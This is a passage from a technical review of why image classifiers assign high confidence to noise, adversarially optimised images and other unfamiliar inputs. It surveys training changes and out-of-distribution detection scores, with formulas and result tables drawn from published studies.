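For the last column of the table, Hein and colleagues used gradients to raise the confidence of each noise image, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results still looked nothing like digits or objects. If $c(x)$ is the network's confidence on image $x$, the two noise columns estimate

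$$\mathbb{E}_x[c(x)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{\|u-x\|_\infty \le 0.3} c(u)\Bigr].$$

The first is the network's average confidence over unselected images. The second is the average of the highest confidence that the search finds near each noise image. A network can have a low value for the first and a value near 1 for the second, as the MNIST network did.

In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, confidence rises from 50% to 99.99% if every value changes by 0.3 in whichever direction increases it. If the directions are chosen at random, confidence typically changes by only about 4 percentage points.

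The MNIST network ranked a random noise image as more unusual than a random real digit 99.8% of the time, but only about 3% of the time after the noise was optimised. Nearly every noise image tested evidently had an image close to it that the network classified with high confidence, though such images could still make up a tiny share of the input space.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

The fall in average confidence may be part of the drift towards a constant answer that Ziomek and colleagues mention. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often move closer to this answer as inputs become less like the training data. The answer is approximately the optimal constant solution, which is the best output for a network that has to ignore its input. For a loss $L$ and $N$ training labels $y_i$, it is

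$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i).$$

If a share $q_k$ of the training labels belongs to class $k$, predicting constant probabilities $p_k$ gives an average cross-entropy loss of $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, which is smallest when $p_k = q_k$. Reversion to this constant prediction therefore produces low confidence only if no class dominates the training data. A network trained on ten equally common classes should drift towards 10% for each, but one trained on images that are 95% benign should drift towards "benign" with 95% confidence.

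Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets: CIFAR-10, a 200-class part of ImageNet, household objects, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, Amazon reviews, and two collections that hold back some subtypes of each class. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches, clip art, blurred faces and skin images from patients in another country.

To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish those inputs from the training data. Their score was the average probability the classifier gave that the unfamiliar inputs came from the unfamiliar set, which ranged from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). They measured drift toward the constant solution by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the network's output and that solution. The divergence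 generally fell as the score rose, with each of three different training losses.

Each result is an average over a set, so individual images may still have received confident labels. Most of the images also showed real objects from the training classes, which makes them very different from static. The score cannot rise above 1, so it cannot rank two sets that are both easy to distinguish from the training data, as clip art and static might be.

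DistilBERT, a text model, was the only transformer in the main tests, and its result is the weakest. Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews to increase the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes, so this selection could itself move the average output towards the constant.

### Weaker signals and bias terms

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector called the bias. Kang and colleagues found that, in the later layers, this product tended to shrink as inputs became less familiar. Suppose three classes have equal biases and the input contributes logits of (6, 0, 0), which gives a confidence of 0.995. If these logits shrink to a tenth, (0.6, 0, 0), confidence falls to 0.48. If they shrink to zero, only the biases remain, and each class gets a probability of one third.

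The signal shrinks because a trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions. Features of training images lie mostly along these directions, while features of unfamiliar images lie more outside them and so shrink more when multiplied by the matrix. Kang and colleagues also calculated that if the signal at a late layer were zero, the biases alone would give almost exactly the optimal constant solution. The shrinking also appeared in an ImageNet network shown sketches, and in small networks with and without layer normalisation. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) had earlier described a similar pattern, in which the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near a single point.

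Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted uncertainty grew towards its constant value. If all outputs simply got smaller, a classifier's confidence would fall without any special pull towards the constant, but that would not explain why the predicted uncertainty grew.

Weaker signals are compatible with the ReLU theorem because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. Kang and colleagues' analysis covers inputs with a length of at most 1. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the logits by 100. A network that shrinks an unfamiliar signal to a hundredth of its usual size therefore still reaches high confidence when the input is about 100 times as long.

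### Exceptions to the drift

Adversarial examples did not follow the pattern. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with a single gradient step and found that the network's outputs were further from the constant solution than on normal digits. The altered digits also produced larger signals in every layer they measured. The researchers suggest that the gradient step aligns an image's features with the network's weights, which would undo the usual shrinking.

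The second exception involved no search. A network trained to estimate age from faces drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred. When the researchers instead added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the network moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues' untested guess is that it used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The result shows that unoptimised noise can also produce strong signals. Hein and colleagues' blotches may have done the same in the CIFAR-10 network that was so confident on them.

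The training objective also determines how cautious the constant answer is. In another experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible decision, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For ten equally common classes, the constant answer is an expected reward of −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. These networks abstained more often as inputs became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers under the same rules almost never abstained, because their training labels did not include "none of these".

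### Length and angle

Confidence can fall because an image's features are weak or because they occur in an unusual combination. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, separate the two by writing the logit of class $k$ as

$$w_k^\top z = \|w_k\| \, \|z\| \cos\theta_k.$$

Here $z$ is the vector of features just before the output layer, $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. The formula treats the bias as one extra feature. The feature norm $\|z\|$ multiplies every logit, so reducing it lowers confidence in the same way as raising the softmax temperature. The largest cosine measures how closely the combination of features matches one of the known classes.

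Two tendencies of ordinary training then lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues call them implicit biases, because nobody builds them in deliberately. (They have nothing to do with the bias terms.)

One factor is the arrangement of the classes. In a trained network with $K$ classes, the weight vectors have similar lengths and point away from each other almost evenly, with a cosine of about $-1/(K-1)$ between any two, so three classes would be about 120 degrees apart. This leaves large regions between the classes where confidence is low. To test the effect of this arrangement, Pearce and colleagues fixed the weight vectors of small networks in different arrangements and trained the remaining layers on three kinds of MNIST digit. All the networks reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with the even arrangement or a normally learned one were good at separating digits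 from pictures of clothing.

The other tendency is filtering. Training pushes a network to keep features that distinguish its classes and discard the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, which reduces the norm, or combines them in ways that match no class, which reduces the largest cosine.

With perfectly even classes and weight vectors of length 1, and if all the other classes are equally far from $z$, confidence is

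$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_{\max}\right)\right]}.$$

Suppose a ten-class network assigns 0.9998 confidence to a familiar image with a feature norm of 10 and a largest cosine of 0.95. Reducing only the norm to 4 lowers confidence to 0.89, and reducing only the cosine to 0.3 lowers it to 0.87. Making both changes lowers it to 0.37. But if the norm is 40, confidence exceeds 0.99999 even with a cosine of 0.3. A large enough norm can therefore produce high confidence despite a low cosine, as happens when an input is scaled far beyond its valid range.

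### A very large random sample

Pearce and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then tested it on $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) random patterns. For each digit, the five patterns that the network classified most confidently were noisy but had features that resembled the digit. This supports the filtering explanation, although the researchers judged the resemblance by eye and knew the labels.

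Even this sample included only about one in every 18 quadrillion of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns. Taking the most confident images from a large sample falls between averaging over random images and searching for high-confidence ones. It can show the upper end of confidence on random images, but it would almost certainly miss patterns as rare as those a gradient-based search can find.

### Extrapolation and overlap

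A network can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar image in two ways. In extrapolation, the image's features lie beyond those of the training images, in a region where the logits are even further apart. In what Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap, the image's features lie among those of the training images, so nothing computed from the final features can distinguish it from them.

To estimate how much extrapolation and overlap each contribute to detection errors, the researchers trained ResNet18 networks on each of five datasets in turn, using the other four as unfamiliar data. They compared a score based on the spread of the class probabilities with one based on the density of training features in the surrounding region. The density score can also flag features that lie beyond the training data, so they attributed its gain in AUROC mainly to extrapolation and the remaining gap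 to 100% to overlap.

| Training data | AUROC, probabilities | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

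Overlap caused more of the loss on average, but extrapolation caused more on the two simplest datasets. The original table gives 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, which must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7 and the mean requires that value. The split depends on the density model being accurate, since any failure of that model counts as overlap. The extrapolation column also includes losses from training classes that resemble each other, where the network has good reason to assign low confidence to some familiar images.

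Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean plants. The density score was almost perfect, and even the ordinary probability score averaged 99.5%. Pretraining probably helped by supplying more varied features. But pets are also easy to tell from satellite images, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scores would work on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training classes.

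Feather and colleagues' metamers are an artificial case of feature overlap, because their late-layer features nearly match those of a real photograph. Pearce and colleagues did not test optimised images, so their percentages do not show how often feature overlap explains high confidence on fooling images.

### Missing familiar features

Filtering also suggests that confidence scores identify a new kind of object by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed as the familiarity hypothesis. A known animal can keep the score high even when an unknown one appears beside it. The score can also fall when most of a known animal is hidden, although nothing new is present.

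The hypothesis is mainly about the largest logit, which can change without affecting confidence if all the logits shift by the same amount. The largest logit and confidence agree better when weaker features also shrink the gaps between logits, as they do in Pearce and colleagues' formula. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still treats logits as measures of familiarity, in a system that looks for new species and new activities in images.

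Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily raise at least one logit and so make a new object look familiar. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a network trained on 20 classes of small photographs and shown images from 180 other classes. A single gradient step raised the median of the largest logit above the 99th percentile of its original values. The opposite attack, which lowers logits, could not push the median below the 1st percentile, so adding familiar features was easier than removing them all.

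The effect on detection depended on which images the researchers altered. Without an attack, the largest logit separated new from known classes with an AUROC of 0.83. When they raised the logits of every image, the order changed little, because the scores of familiar images rose too. When they altered only images from new classes, the AUROC fell to 0.12 after one step and 0.01 after several, so nearly every new image scored as more familiar than the known ones. The study used a single small network, but the weakness follows naturally from using a score that increases with familiar features and has no penalty for strange ones.

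### Large pretrained models

Newer models complicate the explanation based on weak features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined 44 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and models that began as CLIP or SigLIP. They found that unfamiliar images do not generally have smaller feature norms, and in some models their norms were larger than those of familiar images. Black or single-colour images did often produce weak features. A small norm is therefore a common response to certain inputs, but not a dependable sign of unfamiliarity. (Detectors that rely on the norm inherit this problem.)

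Müller and Hein also report how often unfamiliar photographs pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. This rate averaged 52.7% over the 44 models and ranged from 27.0% for a large EVA-02 transformer to 72.0% for a ResNet-50. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, usually lowered the rate.

| Design | Accepted, ImageNet only | Accepted, with larger pretraining |
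|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 62.4% | 43.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 59.7% | 55.9% |
| DeiT3-S/16 | 56.9% | 60.5% |

A model pretrained on 21,000 categories may already have seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar objects, which could explain part of the gain. Some of the unfamiliar collections also contained objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, for which high confidence is not a mistake. But the average acceptance rate was even higher, at 58.9%, on a cleaned collection without those objects.

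The rate also varied with the kind of image. For the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, it was 8.7% on wildlife and plant photographs from iNaturalist, 47.4% on textures, and 60.1% on categories chosen to be close to the ImageNet classes. Classifiers often give high confidence to new categories that closely resemble known ones, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls the "familiarity trap". Feature overlap explains this well, since a related species often has the same features that identify a known bird.

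Natural photographs can also be selected for difficulty. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) sorts unfamiliar classes by difficulty for 525 models. At the hardest level, the models could barely separate them from familiar classes. The study also criticises ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs chosen to fool one ResNet-50, because results on it are especially bad for that network and do not represent general performance. Tests on selected real photographs can therefore misrepresent average performance as much as tests on evolved patterns.

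Each kind of simple synthetic image needs its own test. *In or Out?* (2023) uses 17 kinds, with 400 examples of each, and fails a detector on any kind if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some detectors rejected most single-colour images but accepted completely black ones, which a real system could easily receive. An average over all single colours would have hidden that failure.

### Which explanation fits which input

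Weaker features and the drift towards a constant output best explain responses to sketches, blurred pictures and other altered versions of familiar objects, at least in the convolutional networks that Kang and colleagues tested. Feature overlap better explains responses to new classes that resemble known ones, and this explanation also applies to large pretrained models.

No single explanation covers how networks respond to unselected noise. Filtering can account for the MNIST network's low confidence, but the CIFAR-10 network's high confidence suggests that some noise activates features the network learned from photographs. Pearce and colleagues measured the split between extrapolation and overlap on other image collections, not on noise, so their results don't show which applies here. For inputs scaled far beyond the valid pixel range, growing logits are the natural explanation, and the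 ReLU theorem proves that this growth eventually produces high confidence.

Optimised images can reach high confidence in more than one way. Kang and colleagues' altered digits had unusually strong features, whereas metamers have the features of an ordinary photograph. Weak features and the drift towards a constant offer little protection against such images, because both describe how networks respond to inputs that were not chosen for their effect on the network.

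## Experiments that change the training or the architecture

Changing a classifier's training or design can reduce its confident errors and also test an explanation for them. For example, if the errors arise because the classifier cannot output "none of these", adding a class for meaningless images should prevent them.

### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images to fool one network, added them to the training set as a new class, trained a second network and evolved new images to fool that one. On MNIST, the first round added 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there were of each digit, and each later round added 1,000 more. After 15 rounds the new class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the newest network labelled as digits with very high confidence.

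On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. It took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that their patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They also tested the retrained network on 70 recognisable pictures that visitors to Picbreeder had bred with the same encoding, and the network put 45 of them in the fooling class. So it had learned the style of the pattern generator more than the absence of an object, which helps against this generator but not necessarily against static.

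Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with three searches and three networks. They used 12,000 fooling images per network and retrained only the final layer.

| Network | Search | Median confidence, original | Median confidence, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Patterned | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| AlexNet | Static | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Patterned | 51.6% | 60.1% |
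| ResNet-50 | Static | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patterned | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Static | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.6% | 99.99% |

Retraining with the extra class clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against static, and the search still succeeded there for 35% of the classes. The extra class slowed SPOOF down but did not stop it. SPOOF had 150,000 queries per class against the retrained networks and 50,000 against the originals, so its results for the two do not reflect equal effort.

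AlexNet's median confidence on patterned images fell to 11.7% in the first study but only to 84.0% in the second. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network in the first study. A whole network can learn new features to separate fooling images from photographs, while a new final layer can separate them only if the existing features differ between the two. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is an inference rather than a controlled result.

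These experiments are evidence against the idea that classifiers are so confident mainly because they lack a "none of these" option. Every retrained network had that option, yet in seven of the nine cases in the table the median confidence in an ordinary class stayed above 75%.

### Averaging several networks

Averaging several networks did not prevent fooling images when the search could query the average. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images against the average output of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 90%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, because the other two can contribute no more than 100% each, so these images fooled all three. Images evolved against AlexNet or GoogLeNet alone seldom got the same label from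 the other, but the search against the average found weaknesses that all three networks share.

Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result with slightly altered MNIST digits. An ensemble of twelve networks mislabelled 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one member.

### Low confidence on noise

A third explanation is that ordinary training never penalises confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues added such a penalty in a method called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Its loss is

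$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_{k}\, \log p_k(z)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy on the training images and $z$ is a random noise image. The second term is the average logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. It is lowest when all classes get equal probabilities. With $\lambda = 1$, half of the images in each training batch are noise.

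Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), penalises the highest confidence that a gradient search can find near each noise image:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \max_{k}\, \log p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

The search takes 40 steps during training, and the researchers used 200 steps in the test. The table gives average confidence.

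| Training data | Noise, CEDA | Noise, ACET | Optimised noise, ordinary training | Optimised noise, CEDA | Optimised noise, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

Both methods reduced confidence on plain noise to the minimum. On every dataset except MNIST, only ACET did the same for optimised noise. Test error changed little, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly lower with ACET than with ordinary training (8.44% against 8.87%).

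Random sampling is a poor way to find steep directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, changing each value by 0.3 in a random direction typically raises confidence only from 50% to 54% and increases the penalty by 0.08. The same size of change in the worst direction raises confidence to 99.99% and increases the penalty by 0.69. CEDA trains mostly on random cases, which put little pressure on the classifier to flatten the slope, while ACET trains on the worst cases.

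Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same difference with altered digits. A network trained on digits with random noise added still mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, depending on the noise, while a network trained on adversarial digits mislabelled 17.9%.

ACET's success shows that a ReLU network does not have to be confident about every neighbourhood of noise within the valid pixel range. The benefit for natural images was uneven. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263, but on photographs from CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.764. Penalising blotchy noise apparently does little to lower confidence on pictures that share the features of the training photographs.

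The test also closely resembled the training, with the same kind of noise and the same limit on changes. It did not include evolved patterns or nearly blank canvases. When Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise, the ACET networks still reached 99.9% confidence, as the ReLU theorem predicts. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for this from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network still assigned over 95% confidence to 3.4% of them, and the house-number network to 50.2%.

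### Real images as outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, replaces the noise with real images from another collection. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts it with an extra class. Outlier exposure adds no new output and instead trains the existing outputs towards equal probabilities. For an outlier $x'$, the added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x').$$

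The result depends on which outliers the developers collect. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions between the task's classes, and that training a classifier to handle many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy on the task.

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images, can also make it uncertain about unusual images of familiar objects, such as horses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new kinds of object, though not of MNIST digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the known classes.

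Training outliers towards equal probabilities also discards the information that an unknown animal looks more like a dog than a truck. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target for each outlier, which lowers confidence while keeping some of this information.

### Comparing inputs with stored examples

Radial basis function networks are designed to guarantee limited confidence on inputs far from the training data, including images optimised by a search. This supports the view that confidence on such inputs depends on how a network extrapolates, but the design reduces accuracy.

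In the earlier example with $\gamma = 1$, all ten probabilities are close to 10% beyond a distance of 2.64. A new CIFAR-10 photograph that differs from its nearest training image by 0.1 in each pixel value is 5.5 away, so the network would also assign each class a probability close to 10%. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.01 widens the bumps, but if their weights stay the same, the guarantee starts only at a distance of 26.4, nearly half the diagonal of the pixel space.

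Goodfellow and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with deeper networks of similar units. Every version that resisted adversarial changes had high error even on its training data.

Krotov and Hopfield (2017) had more success on MNIST with a related idea in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*. Their network compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns, raises each positive match score to a power $n$ and combines the results. Match scores of 1 and 0.8 contribute 1 and 0.64 when $n = 2$, but 1 and about 0.001 when $n = 30$. Many partial matches therefore add up when the power is low, but the closest matches dominate when it is high, and most of the learned patterns then come to resemble whole digits.

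The researchers started from faint noise and used gradients to find an image that each network would classify as a given digit. For $n = 2$ the images were speckled noise, and for $n = 20$ or $30$ they looked like handwritten digits. The $n = 2$ network classified its noise images with 98.5% average confidence, but the high-power networks gave the same images only about 10%. Test error hardly changed, at 1.51% for $n = 2$ and 1.80% for $n = 30$.

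This result is a counterexample to the idea that discriminative training inevitably produces fooling images, because the network learned only to label digits. But Krotov and Hopfield give no guarantee, so a different search might still find meaningless images with high scores. They also judged the images by eye and tested only small networks without convolutional layers. Using the same high powers in ordinary networks helped less, so the powers alone do not explain the result.

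### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, return to the extra class but change how its logit grows. If $G_j(x)$ are the features just before the output layer, their method, PreLoad, computes the extra logit as

$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0.$$

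The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while the extra class's logit grows with their squares. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can approach 100% confidence as an input moves away along a ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class eventually has the largest logit in almost every direction.

The extra class may overtake the ordinary classes only at very large feature values. Suppose there is one feature with value $t$, two ordinary classes with logits $5t$ and 0, and an extra class with logit $0.1t^2$. At $t = 20$ the logits are 100, 0 and 40, so the first class has almost 100% confidence. The extra class's logit matches the first class's at $t = 50$ and exceeds it only beyond that. Because the guarantee is about the limit, it doesn't establish what happens for images with valid pixel values.

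Rashid and colleagues made far-away test inputs by multiplying uniform noise by 10,000. They also tested six ordinary datasets, including two kinds of noise. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. DDU, in the last row, is a method based on distances between features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary collections | CIFAR-100, ordinary collections |
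|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| DDU | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |

The ordinary extra class was unreliable on scaled noise. Its 20% figure is an average over five runs with an error margin of 20 points, which would fit one run failing completely and four succeeding. It did about as well as PreLoad on the ordinary collections, so the gain there seems to come from training an extra class on 300,000 outlier images, not from the squared features. The main tests include no optimised images, and Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work.

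### Uncertain weights and distances between features

The Bayesian methods that need the least computation average predictions over many settings of only the last layer's weights. In the earlier two-class example, this averaging made confidence level off near 97.7% far along a ray. If the slope of the logit gap varied half as much between samples, confidence would level off at 99.997%, so Kristiadi and colleagues' guarantee does not keep confidence below even 99%. They later developed an extension to correct this limitation. Rashid and colleagues object that the extension was designed only for inputs far from the data, with nearby unfamiliar inputs as an afterthought.

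Distance-aware methods check whether an input's features are close to those of the training images. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training features and treats a low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Features far from the training features get a low density, but an image can be far from every photograph and still have ordinary features. Distance-aware designs therefore often constrain the layers so that distant inputs keep distant features. The layers still cannot preserve every pixel difference between images, because recognising an object means ignoring many of them.

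Feather and colleagues' metamers show a limit shared by PreLoad, last-layer Bayesian methods and DDU. All three compute their result from the final features, so an image whose features match those of a real photograph gets the same result as the photograph. The methods' guarantees cannot rule out such images, and searching for metamers in these networks would directly test how easily they arise.

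A method that works on the input itself can give a stronger guarantee. CCU, which Meinke and Hein published in 2020, combines a classifier with two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs. If $q_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$, the final probability is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q_k(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

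Where the second density is 99 times the first, a ten-class network's confidence cannot exceed 10.9%, whatever the classifier's output, so no search within that region can find an input with higher confidence. But the density models determine where the region lies, and they may still place some meaningless images among the familiar ones.

### Synthesised outliers

Recent methods try to create outliers that are more useful than random noise, without collecting real ones. Several build them from features instead of pixels. In *VMF-GOS*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample points from a low-probability ring around the training features, and *BootOOD* derives artificial outliers from the training features.

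*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) creates outliers for training by starting at the centre of a class and moving in directions in which its features normally vary little. It stops where the point is more unusual than 95% to 99% of held-out examples, so the outliers are neither too easy nor indistinguishable from real features. In the four main tests, the unfamiliar inputs were recoloured digits, new dog breeds, defective products and photographs of other eye diseases. The average AUROC, the chance that a score ranks an unfamiliar input as more unusual than a familiar one, rose from 84.6% to 93.5%. None of these inputs were found by searching for high confidence, so the gain does not show that the method resists fooling images. Because the outliers are built only from unusual features, they also do not directly train the classifier against metamers.

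Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, tested their method, OTIS, on optimised noise. OTIS compresses the training images into short codes and divides the space of codes into one cell per image with a mathematical matching procedure. It picks the boundaries between neighbouring cells whose codes point in the most different directions, blends the codes on either side and turns the blends back into images. The network then learns to give every class equal probability on these ambiguous images. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. VOS is an earlier method that creates outliers in feature space.

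| Method | Test error | Confidence, optimised noise | Confidence, CIFAR-100 photographs | Confidence, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8% | 98.9% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| CEDA | 8.6% | 43.0% | 80.2% | 71.6% |
| ACET | 6.9% | 10.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| CCU, trained with noise | 5.9% | 10.0% | 76.0% | 72.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.8% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 55.8% |
| VOS | 5.8% | 95.6% | 81.0% | 73.2% |
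| OTIS | 7.5% | 26.4% | 64.8% | 13.2% |

ACET reduced confidence on optimised noise to the minimum but hardly changed it on house numbers, while outlier exposure did almost the reverse. A method's success on other image collections is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists a search for high-confidence inputs. OTIS did reasonably well on both, with some increase in test error. ACET had lower confidence than OTIS on optimised noise for four of Tang and colleagues' five training sets and tied on the fifth, although they describe OTIS as superior on optimised inputs. CCU trained with noise also reached the minimum on all five, but on CIFAR-100 it raised the test error from 23.0% to 50.7%.

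The unfamiliar inputs in the ImageNet experiments were all real images from other collections, so the results do not show whether OTIS resists optimised images at ImageNet's scale. With OTIS, between 49% and 68% of unfamiliar photographs passed a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, compared with 53% to 72% after ordinary training. OTIS also raised test error from 23.9% to 26.4%.

Changes to training can also worsen overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied defences against model inversion, in which an attacker searches for an image that reveals a face from a network's training data. Under three defences, networks assigned high confidence to the faces of people absent from the training data. The researchers attribute part of the protection to this overconfidence, because the attacker's search reaches high confidence and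 stalls before it gets close to the real face. Input Mixup, which trains the network on blends of images, gave the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight settings without raising confidence on unfamiliar inputs above that of an undefended network.

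## Tests of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can leave its classifier unchanged and add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is beyond a threshold. The system doesn't use the classifier's label for a rejected input. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold.

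### How the scores work

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The energy score uses the same logits $f_k(x)$ but keeps their absolute level, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Energy-based detection treats inputs with low energy as familiar. The logits (2, 0, 0) and (−998, −1000, −1000) both give a confidence of 0.787, but their energies are −2.24 and 997.76. Energy can therefore be used to detect inputs that match no class well, if the network gives them low logits. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged.

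Distance scores compare an image's features $\phi(x)$ with those of the training images. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_{c}\; (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that describes how features vary within classes. Small differences from the class average add a lot to the distance in directions where familiar images hardly vary. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. An image that differs from the class average by 2 in the first feature has a distance of 1, but one that differs by 0.5 in the second has a distance of 25. Müller and Hein's version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length 1, because a vector's original length is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity.

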